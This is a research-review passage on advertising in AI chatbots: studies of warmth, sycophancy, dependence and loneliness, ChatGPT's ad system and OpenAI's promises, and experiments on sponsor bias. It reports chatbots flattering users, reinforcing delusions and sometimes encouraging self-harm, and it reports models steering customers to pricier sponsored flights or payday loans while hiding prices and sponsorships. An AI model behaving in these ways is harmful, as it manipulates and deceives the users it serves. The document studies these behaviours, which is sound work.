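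Kirk and colleagues found that talking about emotions increased reliance by 8.6 points compared with having to debate British policy. Fang and colleagues had found slightly less dependence after personal conversations than after open-ended ones, but people in the open-ended conversations were also free to bring up their feelings.

Attachment peaked at about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of about 0.28, so companies could make their chatbots somewhat warmer before users began to object. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such upward trend in sycophancy, so a chatbot can become friendlier without agreeing more.

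A company without advertisers can still end up with a warm chatbot. If it trains on ratings of single answers, or tests a new version on people for only a few days, it will see the early appeal but miss the decline. Even a longer A/B test could favour the warmer version if it counted return visits, since attached users keep coming back.

### Flattery and other people

Sycophancy could also make people dependent indirectly, if it makes talking to friends seem like hard work. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested this in five studies with 3,075 people (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, 2026).

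In one of them, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected that making that person understand them would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. The effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations. The study did not check whether participants went on to have the conversation they had imagined.

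Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a fourth group had none. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so the trial tested flattery where it was most likely to matter.

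By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot. This comparison doesn't show whether flattery made people less satisfied or neutral advice made them more so. People with the sycophantic chatbot still spent just as much time with other people.

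The neutral chatbot also provides a comparison missing from the earlier experiments on whether people like flattery, because it was less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot without being hostile. When 500 people briefly tried all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful. People with personal problems therefore seem to want more validation than a neutral chatbot gives, though this doesn't show that they want more than today's products already provide.

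### What happens over a year

Longer studies have had to do without random assignment. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and managed to survey 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later. People who were more engaged at the second survey had lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being at the first, and most of this link was associated with spending less time with people in person.

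This fits the idea that companion apps displace human company. But Zhang and colleagues measured later app use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Someone who moves to a new city might lose touch with friends, become unhappy and then turn to the app. The effects were also tiny, and heavy use at the start did not by itself predict lower well-being a year later.

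Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, had more data to separate cause from effect. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries, four times over a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported feeling more isolated on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using them more did not predict feeling less connected. Dunn said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that turning to AI can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness. That is a fair reading of the answers to the isolation question, but the broader and more stable measure doesn't support it.

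### Delusional spirals and lawsuits

The most serious cases are too rare for these trials to detect. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had reinforced delusions. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, others believed their chatbot was conscious, and one of the 19 died by suicide.

The researchers advertised for users who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and obtained other logs through the Human Line Project, a support group. Journalists referred some participants, so these people were not a random sample. The researchers then discarded logs that showed no sign of delusions and logs they could not read.

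More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy, defined broadly enough to include restating what the user had said, which any attentive listener might do. More worryingly, 37.5% of messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in just over half of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about one in ten.

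When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic. Moore and colleagues can't tell which, and they had no logs from heavy users without delusions for comparison. If a chatbot flatters everyone equally, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people in particular came to harm, although it may still have been dangerous for them.

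Most of the conversations that the researchers could match to a model were with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations as one of the situations where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. This design weakness affects the people who use ChatGPT most.

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. Complaints and chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote to someone in crisis, and sometimes that it wrote something indefensible. They can't show how often such responses occur, because people don't sue over conversations that helped them. They also can't easily show what would have happened without the chatbot, a question a court may have to decide.

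### Would it matter who pays?

Some users will probably become more attached to a chatbot if the company makes it warmer, and turn to it more readily for advice if the company makes it more sycophantic. Researchers do not know how often this leads to lasting dependence.

None of these studies compares ad-funded chatbots with paid ones. Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues built their own versions, which earned no money. OpenAI and MIT studied ChatGPT before it had ads, so the dependence they measured developed without advertising revenue. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI's users from 2024 to 2026, during which the company introduced ads, but they did not examine whether the ads made a difference. The study of goodbyes included apps with and without ads but did not measure dependence.

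Comparing ChatGPT's subscribers with free users who see ads would not show whether ads worsen dependence either. Attached users have more reason to pay, as some did to get GPT-4o back, so subscribers could be more dependent than free users even if ads made dependence worse. To isolate the effect of ads, researchers would have to show them to a random selection of free users, then follow those who see ads and those who don't for months.

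## How do ads in ChatGPT work, and what has OpenAI promised?

Since February 2026, ChatGPT has shown ads on some plans but not others. Whether the ads could change the chatbot's behaviour depends partly on what advertisers pay for and partly on whether the model that writes the answers receives any information about the ads.

### From a US test to 89 countries

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced the plan to test ads on 16 January. The US test began on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the free and Go plans. Within six weeks, ads from over 600 advertisers were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $100 million, or about $2 million a week, according to Reuters figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*.

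At first, advertisers had to spend at least $50,000 and paid each time an ad appeared. In early May OpenAI opened a self-service Ads Manager in the United States, dropped the minimum and let advertisers pay per click, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

The expansion abroad then sped up, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*.

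| Date in 2026 | Markets added |
|---|---|
| 9 February | United States |
| Spring, announced 26 March | Canada, Australia, New Zealand |
| By 11 August | United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan, South Korea |
| Late August | 31 European countries |
| 23 September | Seven more Asian markets, for a total above 60 |
| 21 October | 26 more countries |

The October expansion brought the total to 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83, which is probably a mistake, because it also gives a September total of 63, and adding 26 makes 89.

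OpenAI also said in October that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information put the number at 20,000 in late August. The October figure includes everyone who has ever bought an ad, so fewer may be active at any one time.

On 31 August OpenAI reported that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, or about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. A Plus subscriber pays that much every day and a half. The $1 average somewhat understates ad revenue per user who sees ads, since OpenAI had not yet introduced them everywhere and many users were on plans without them.

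The August rate was still far below OpenAI's target of $2.5 billion for 2026, which Axios reported along with a target of $100 billion for 2030. Ads had been running for about 200 days, and even if they had earned at the August rate from the start, they would have brought in only about $550 million. To reach the 2026 target, OpenAI would have needed an average rate of nearly $6 billion a year from September to December.

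OpenAI has since looked for more buyers. In September, *Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT* (Adams, 2026) described a US pilot that sells ChatGPT ads through Amazon's ad-buying platform. By early November, OpenAI had also signed deals with two advertising technology firms to fill unused space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. If OpenAI already has more ad space than it can sell, longer conversations would mostly add unsold space and so earn it little for now.

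### How the system picks an ad

OpenAI published an engineering account of its ad system in October, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises. According to that account, if someone has spent several messages planning a new kitchen and asks which flooring copes best with water, ChatGPT generates the answer separately from any ads.

1. **Reading the conversation.** The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for similar topics. It considers several turns, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, so an earlier remark about a tight budget could count as well as the latest question.
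2. **Retrieving candidates.** It searches for ads whose embeddings are close to those of the conversation. The search is approximate, which makes it faster but means it can miss a good match.
3. **Nominating ads.** A language model trained for the job interprets the chat and puts forward candidates.
4. **Checking and filtering.** Further checks assess whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to get a response. Filters apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates.
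5. **Holding the auction.** A separate tool, not the language model, decides which ad wins and what the advertiser pays.
6. **Displaying the ad.** Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below ChatGPT's answer. If the ad arrives too late or fails a last check, the user gets the answer without it.

Advertisers can influence the matching by writing "context hints", which describe the conversations where their product might be relevant. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, says these hints don't guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation.

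The same page calls the auction a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but gives no formula. In the usual version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the ad with the highest result wins. The winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up:

price = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance) / winner's relevance

Suppose relevance is just the chance that the user clicks. One flooring shop bids $5 a click and has a 1% chance of getting one, so its ad is worth 5 cents per showing. A second shop bids $4 and has a 2% chance, so its ad is worth 8 cents. The second shop wins despite its lower bid and pays $0.05 / 0.02, or $2.50, if the user clicks. OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click, so these bids are realistic.

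The weighting favours relevant ads, but a higher bid can still beat a more relevant ad. If the first shop raised its bid to $9, its ad would be worth 9 cents and would beat one that was twice as likely to interest the user. In February, OpenAI told users that when several advertisers competed, it would first show the ad "most relevant to your chat". That may have been accurate for the early test, but it leaves out the role of bids in an auction.

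Keeping ads relevant is also hard. In August MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate, but that results after the click were disappointing.

### What the answering model receives

The ad system can freely use information from the conversation. If the user has left personalisation on, it can also use past chats and the user's reactions to earlier ads.

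Much less information flows from the ads to the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. Asad Awan, OpenAI's head of monetisation, says the model gets no information about an ad unless the user asks about it, according to Search Engine Land. An "Ask ChatGPT" button next to the ad passes the ad's content to the model, which can then comment on the product using what it has stored about the user. Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's apps, thought the button would "reinforce neutrality", according to MediaPost's *Simo*. It could do so if ChatGPT will advise people against buying an advertiser's product.

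The ad system also runs on separate models and code, so a failure there doesn't delay the answer. This separation protects well against the crudest kind of bias, in which a flooring company's ad makes ChatGPT recommend its floors in the same conversation. But it doesn't affect choices OpenAI makes earlier, when it trains a model or picks a version to release. For example, a version that steered more conversations towards shopping in an A/B test would probably earn more from ads, even if the model never received any.

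OpenAI says advertisers don't receive users' chats, only totals such as the number of views and clicks. But a click takes the user to the advertiser's site, and the link can include a tag that identifies the campaign. If a shop aimed that campaign at conversations about kitchen leaks, it could reasonably guess what the visitor had been discussing.

Advertisers also send data back to OpenAI. A "pixel", a piece of code on the advertiser's site, can report that a visitor bought something, and a second tool sends the same kind of information from the advertiser's servers. OpenAI uses both to measure and improve campaigns. By August, advertisers in most campaigns paid per click or aimed for outcomes such as purchases.

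### From a card to a conversation

At launch, an ad was a labelled card under the answer. OpenAI had already said in January that people might soon be able to ask questions directly through an ad, and it began testing this in September. *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the business.

Sponsored agents make it harder for users to interpret OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. A sponsored agent's replies can be consistent with that promise in a narrow sense, because they aren't ChatGPT's. But the agent speaks for a company that wants to sell something, and someone used to trusting ChatGPT may not be more cautious with the agent.

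On 5 October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a visual ad format that would appear while ChatGPT worked on a request. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reported that the ads would first appear while people waited for ChatGPT to generate an image. A US test with a small group of advertisers was due to start later that month. OpenAI said it would label the ads clearly and keep them separate from the finished image.

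The card appears under an answer the user can already read, whereas the new format appears during the wait for an image, when there is nothing else to look at. That gives OpenAI slightly less reason to make image generation faster, though impatient users and the cost of computing probably matter much more. OpenAI then released a format with several images as an open beta on 26 October, according to its *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*.

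### The promises and who could check them

OpenAI set out its advertising principles in January. The table gives the main promises and how far someone outside the company could test them.

| Promise | Could an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|
| Ads are labelled and separate from answers | Yes, by looking at them |
| Plus, Pro and business plans carry no ads | Yes, by subscribing |
| Ads don't influence answers | Partly, by comparing answers with ads on and off |
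| Advertisers can't see conversations | Partly, by examining what advertisers receive |
| No ads for users under 18 | Partly, with test accounts |
| No ads near sensitive topics | Partly, with test conversations |
| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent | No, not without internal records |
| User trust comes before revenue | No, not without internal records |

Researchers could test answer independence fairly easily because free users can turn ads off. They could put the same shopping questions to two sets of free accounts, one with ads and one without, and count how often each set got a recommendation for an advertiser's product. If ads changed individual answers, the counts should differ. The test would miss any bias that OpenAI had trained into the model, because that bias would affect both sets equally.

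OpenAI also said it would always offer an ad-free option, including a paid plan, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* noted that this promise leaves the company free to put ads on other paid plans later.

The promise most relevant to engagement-seeking is "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It is useful, but it doesn't cover return visits, which OpenAI does track. Turley's goal of increasing daily users by 5% would have been compatible with the promise, as would people opening ChatGPT ten times a day for a minute each.

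OpenAI has also repeated its promise about time spent less often than the others. When the test began in February, its post covered the same principles, but the passage on "long-term value" no longer mentioned time spent. The post ended by saying that independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users would "always remain true". The August announcement also left out time spent. These omissions do not amount to withdrawing the promise, and both posts referred readers to the original principles.

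The state attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI in June may get the internal records needed to check this promise.

In March, OpenAI said that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. It did not publish the figures, and trust could take longer than six weeks to change.

### Minors and sensitive conversations

OpenAI's promises about minors and sensitive topics were more tentative. In January and February it said that "during our test" it would not show ads in accounts of users who said they were under 18 or who it predicted were. Ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In its later help page for advertisers, OpenAI keeps the rule on minors and says its safeguards are "designed to prevent" ads in sensitive contexts.

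The age rule relies on account information. By May, advertisers in the United States could also reach logged-out users, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. A 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT without logging in has no account for OpenAI to check, and the help page doesn't explain how the rule would protect that user.

The boundary around health topics is also unclear. In October, OpenAI publicised results for advertisers including WeightWatchers and the wellness brand Dose, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Their ads may have appeared beside conversations about recipes, which the rule would allow. But a question about a filling low-calorie dinner can come from someone planning meals or from someone with an eating disorder, and the system has to tell them apart. OpenAI said it was developing pilots in which outside firms would assess whether ads appeared in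 suitable places. The pilots are meant mainly to reassure advertisers, although users could benefit too.

The rule also covers only where an ad appears. If a user discusses her divorce on Monday and asks for a soup recipe on Tuesday, she should see no ad on Monday. But personalised ads can draw on past chats, so the divorce might still affect which ad she sees under the recipe. Neither the January post nor the February one rules this out.

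Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts has written to AI companies with questions about advertising in their chatbots and has proposed a Youth AI Privacy Act. OpenAI's protections for minors are its own policy. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about what it does, but the company can still change its policy openly. A law could set one rule for every chatbot, including those from companies that haven't promised any protections.

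### What other assistants do

Microsoft's Copilot handles ads much like ChatGPT does. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) compared the companies' official positions as of May. Copilot's ads appear below the answer and depend on the whole conversation in that session. An "ad voice" explains how each ad relates to the user's discussion.

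Google shows ads above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. But two days before OpenAI's January announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot app, Goldman reported. In May, Qiu and Mei found no official description of ads in the app. Google can wait because it already earns about $265 billion a year from advertising.

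Perplexity, an AI search engine, lets users in the United States buy products without leaving the service, but says companies cannot pay to appear among its product listings. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads.

Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented system that auctions a place in the text of an answer. The closest was Google's AI Overviews, which includes ads within the overview but keeps them as separate units.

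## Do advertising incentives change what a chatbot recommends?

A company can place an ad beside a chatbot's answer without changing the answer, much as a newspaper prints ads beside its articles. It can also slant the answer, so that the chatbot recommends a sponsor's product as if the advice were impartial. Brin and Page feared this bias in search engines, and a chatbot could have it without being designed to prolong conversations.

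OpenAI sells ads beside ChatGPT's answers and promises that the answers will "remain independent and unbiased". Most experiments on chatbot advertising instead test answers slanted towards sponsors. They show what could happen if a company told its chatbot to favour sponsors, but they are only weak evidence about what ChatGPT does now.

An ad can sway a model that reads it. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled ad for a drug raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. OpenAI says its answering model normally receives no ads, so the risk is greatest when a user clicks "Ask ChatGPT" for its opinion of an advertised product.

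### A choice between two flights

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models play a travel assistant on a booking website. The website's instructions mildly favoured three sponsoring airlines, for example by asking the model to "prioritize displaying" their flights. A customer asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or a similar one on another airline for $500–699. The researchers describe the sponsored flight as nearly twice as expensive, but these ranges make it more than twice the price on average.

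Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates varied widely, even among leading models.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

Companies have since replaced these models, so the individual scores are a poor guide to today's chatbots. Larger models won't necessarily treat customers better than smaller ones. They did in the Claude and Gemini families, but they favoured sponsors more in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

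The models were following a request from the website that deployed them. The experiment therefore measures how far a model puts the company's wishes above the customer's interests. It doesn't show that models favour sponsors without being asked, though that distinction matters little to a customer who overpays by $700.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed wealthy. On average, they recommended it 64.1% of the time to customers such as neurosurgeons and senior attorneys, and 48.6% of the time to customers such as warehouse and fast-food workers. Some of this gap may reflect the reason for the trip, because the wealthy customers were mostly travelling for pleasure and the others were dealing with emergencies.

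Wu and colleagues therefore ran another test in which they stated the customer's wealth and the website's commission. They described the models' choices with a formula:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost / customer's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the customer's cost and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. An extra $750 is 150% of the wealth of someone with $500, but less than 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but less consistently to the commission.

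In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model recommended the sponsored flight to customers with $500 in 10–15% of cases, and to customers with $200,000 in 88–93%. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most seven percentage points. A small sponsorship deal might therefore bias the recommendations of a website's chatbot about as much as a large one.

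### What the models left out

In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, the customer asked the assistant to book a flight with a specific airline. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and most usually did.

The researchers found no false statements about the flights. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they concealed prices 21% of the time on average and failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus never hid prices and hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably than the customer's choice, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. The instructions hadn't asked for disclosure, so a company might fix much of this problem by adding a sentence that asks for it.

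The most worrying results involved people short of money. Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote two payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". The user then described a problem such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent. Nine of the models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so at most 1% of the time, which shows that a model can receive this instruction and still treat such a loan as unhelpful.

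### What the replication confirmed

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments in May 2026 on ten models that anyone can download, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from the original study. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models 53%. All ten downloadable models favoured the sponsor more often when the customer seemed wealthy.

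These results confirm that a mild instruction can slant many models' advice. But only three of the twelve models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, compared with 18 of the original 23. The choice of grader could account for some of the difference. Maier and colleagues used language models to grade the replies, and the downloadable models' average was 47%, 65% or 71% depending on which of three graders scored the same text.

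The researchers also ran into three problems when they rebuilt the experiment from its published description:

- Their grader had too little room to write. It used all of it on reasoning and returned no verdict, so the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7%.
- Some models put their answers in a different part of the output, so the program saved blank replies.
- The grader could see the models' private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors. It wrongly concluded that the models had told the customer, and the rate of concealment appeared to be 3% instead of roughly 96%.

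All three mistakes made the models look more honest than they were. An auditor who made one of them could easily have cleared a chatbot that was favouring sponsors.

The replication found even higher rates of payday-loan promotion, in 958 of 1,000 replies from the downloadable models and all 200 from the OpenAI models. But the program counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the reply was a warning. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few to support such a precise estimate, since finding no errors among them would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

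### A short request that protects customers

Maier and colleagues also tested ways customers could avoid sponsored recommendations. When the customer asked the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the downloadable models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models.

Despite the paper's title, the table may not have mattered much, because the request also told the model to choose by price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, reduced the rate in the downloadable models to 2.4%. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser reduced it only to 20%.

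A clear rule therefore works well when the customer knows what she wants and thinks to say it. Such a rule is harder to write for choosing a novel or a therapist. Maier and colleagues argue that such requests also won't protect people from harmful products, because someone who urgently needs money can't compare offers. They did not test the request with payday loans.

Instructions from the company were less reliable. When Maier and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-4o still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%. In the original study, similar instructions often made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini more likely to favour the sponsor. The website's request to favour sponsors was still in place, so the models had conflicting instructions. A company that wants impartial advice would do better to remove that request than to add an instruction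 against it.

### Do people notice?

The flight experiments had no human customers, but in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

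Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The table's last column gives the average share of these guesses that were correct, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
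| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference by itself. But the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them, and only 22% of those people noticed any bias.

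The persuasion was hard to spot partly because the chatbots rarely invented anything, so a reader could check every claim and still miss the bias. They wrote roughly 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and often added caveats about its competitors. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives.

The labels seem to have offered little protection, but the experiment doesn't show that they were useless. Given the margin of error, they could have reduced sponsored choices by up to 12 percentage points or made no difference. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with a separate round of recruitment.

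The neutral chatbot is the closest match to ChatGPT's ads, and its effect was small. The match isn't exact, because the neutral chatbot mixed unlabelled sponsored books with its other recommendations, while ChatGPT puts labelled ads below the answer. The persuasive chatbot with labels is more like OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, which talk to users on behalf of an advertiser.

Salvi and colleagues found no clear differences in how well five leading models persuaded people. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had been among the more restrained in the flight experiment. They may have complied in this study because the instruction was more explicit, or because recommending one book over another seemed harmless.

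The experiment also provides little evidence that people ended up worse off. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. When participants could swap their book for a $1 bonus, 30% to 39% of each group kept it, with no clear difference between groups. After participants learned which books the system had promoted, this share fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups. A sponsor with an overpriced or unsuitable product could do much more harm.

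### Labels and position

Earlier work had found that people miss ads inside answers. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, one that wove unlabelled ads into its answers, or one that did the same but added a small "Sponsored" link. Most people who saw ads noticed the brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of those shown the link missed it.

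Participants rated the more advanced version of the chatbot, based on GPT-4o, as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than with no ads. Some participants apparently mistook links to products for sources. One person asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it said no. Each version had only about 30 users, so the differences in ratings are imprecise. The chatbot also advertised a product nearly eight times per conversation on average, so people might find less frequent ads even harder to spot.

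In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where to put an ad when the answer itself stays the same. They took 258 conversations and inserted an ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People then compared the versions in pairs, with and without a "Sponsored" label, making 18,576 judgments in all.

The researchers turned overall preferences into scores that add up to one across the four positions, so 0.25 is average. When the ad was labeled, people preferred it after the answer (0.364) to late in the answer (0.252), but when it was unlabeled, they preferred it late in the answer (0.352) to after it (0.281). They disliked ads before the answer in both cases.

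People also said they would be most likely to click on a labelled ad if it came after the answer. This supports ChatGPT's current format, because a company that labels its ads can put them where users mind them least without losing clicks. But the results for unlabelled ads show why a company shouldn't rely on users' preferences alone. People may like a hidden ad because it interrupts them less, or because they don't recognise it as an ad. The study didn't compare an answer containing an ad with the same answer without one, so it can't show how much people dislike ads in general.

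### Has anyone checked ChatGPT's answers?

A company could slant its chatbot's advice by adding one sentence to the chatbot's instructions, and many users wouldn't notice. Users therefore depend on the company's policy and on outsiders who can check whether the company follows it. The law offers some protection too. Wu and colleagues point out that hiding a sponsorship could violate the US ban on deceptive advertising, but regulators would first have to discover it.

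Nobody appears to have published an audit comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after ads arrived. Existing audits look mainly at the ads. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa's *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026) examines who sees them. Their study with Ro Encarnación collected 3,602 ads using 91 simulated accounts, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The ads were "clearly separated" from the answers, as OpenAI had promised.

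The same study found that accounts representing lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so a difference of $50,000 would reduce them by more than half. The researchers could not tell why. Even if the pattern is not deliberate, it means that any bias that came with the ads might affect people with less money most.

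A study by SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing tools, comes closer to testing the answers. Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT listed the advertiser among an answer's sources in 3.63% of cases and mentioned its brand in 4.44%. If ChatGPT were heavily favouring its advertisers, it would probably mention them more often. But the study can't rule out a smaller bias, because it doesn't show how often ChatGPT would have mentioned the same brands without ads.

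SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* also found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts, although OpenAI had said it would keep them away from health topics. Some of these prompts may have been ordinary shopping questions that OpenAI doesn't consider sensitive. Even so, the result shows why outsiders need to test whether a company follows its policy.

A before-and-after comparison would be difficult now because OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's models several times since February. Researchers could instead follow individual brands as they start and stop advertising. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a mattress company in 10% of relevant answers before its first ad campaign and 14% afterwards, while similar companies that never advertise rise from 10% to 13%. Advertising could explain at most about one percentage point of the increase, provided the brands would otherwise have followed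 the same trend. Unlike a comparison of accounts with ads on and off, this test could detect bias that OpenAI had introduced through training.

Auditors would also need to be careful about using language models to grade the answers. When Ai and colleagues swapped the order of the two versions they were comparing, eight leading models gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average.

Outsiders can test a chatbot's answers, but they can't see the instructions or training data behind them. NYU Stern argues that users therefore can't check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted ChatGPT to favour a product. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent auditors should examine both the instructions and the chatbot's behaviour. Checking the instructions could reveal a request to favour sponsors, while testing behaviour could catch a preference learned in training.

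## Do Meta's chatbots, funded by advertising, behave differently?

Meta earns almost all of its money from ads, so its chatbots are the natural comparison for ChatGPT and Replika. In the third quarter of 2026, ads brought in $63.1 billion (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*) of its $64.6 billion in total revenue (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). If advertising is a main cause of engagement-seeking and emotional dependence, Meta's chatbots should produce more of both.

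### The assistant and the characters

Meta AI is an assistant that answers questions and makes images, much like ChatGPT. It has its own app and website, but Meta has also built it into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which people already use to keep up with friends. Meta also offers AI characters, which are more like those on Character.AI. People design them in a tool called AI Studio. A character might be a chef or a film buff, and it remembers earlier chats.

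More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI by October 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that daily users had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt the assistant that spring, and that people used it most on WhatsApp. Many of them probably came across it while doing something else. Nine in ten US internet users had heard of Meta AI but only 28.3% had tried it, according to a survey in EMARKETER's *Meta AI’s paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption*.

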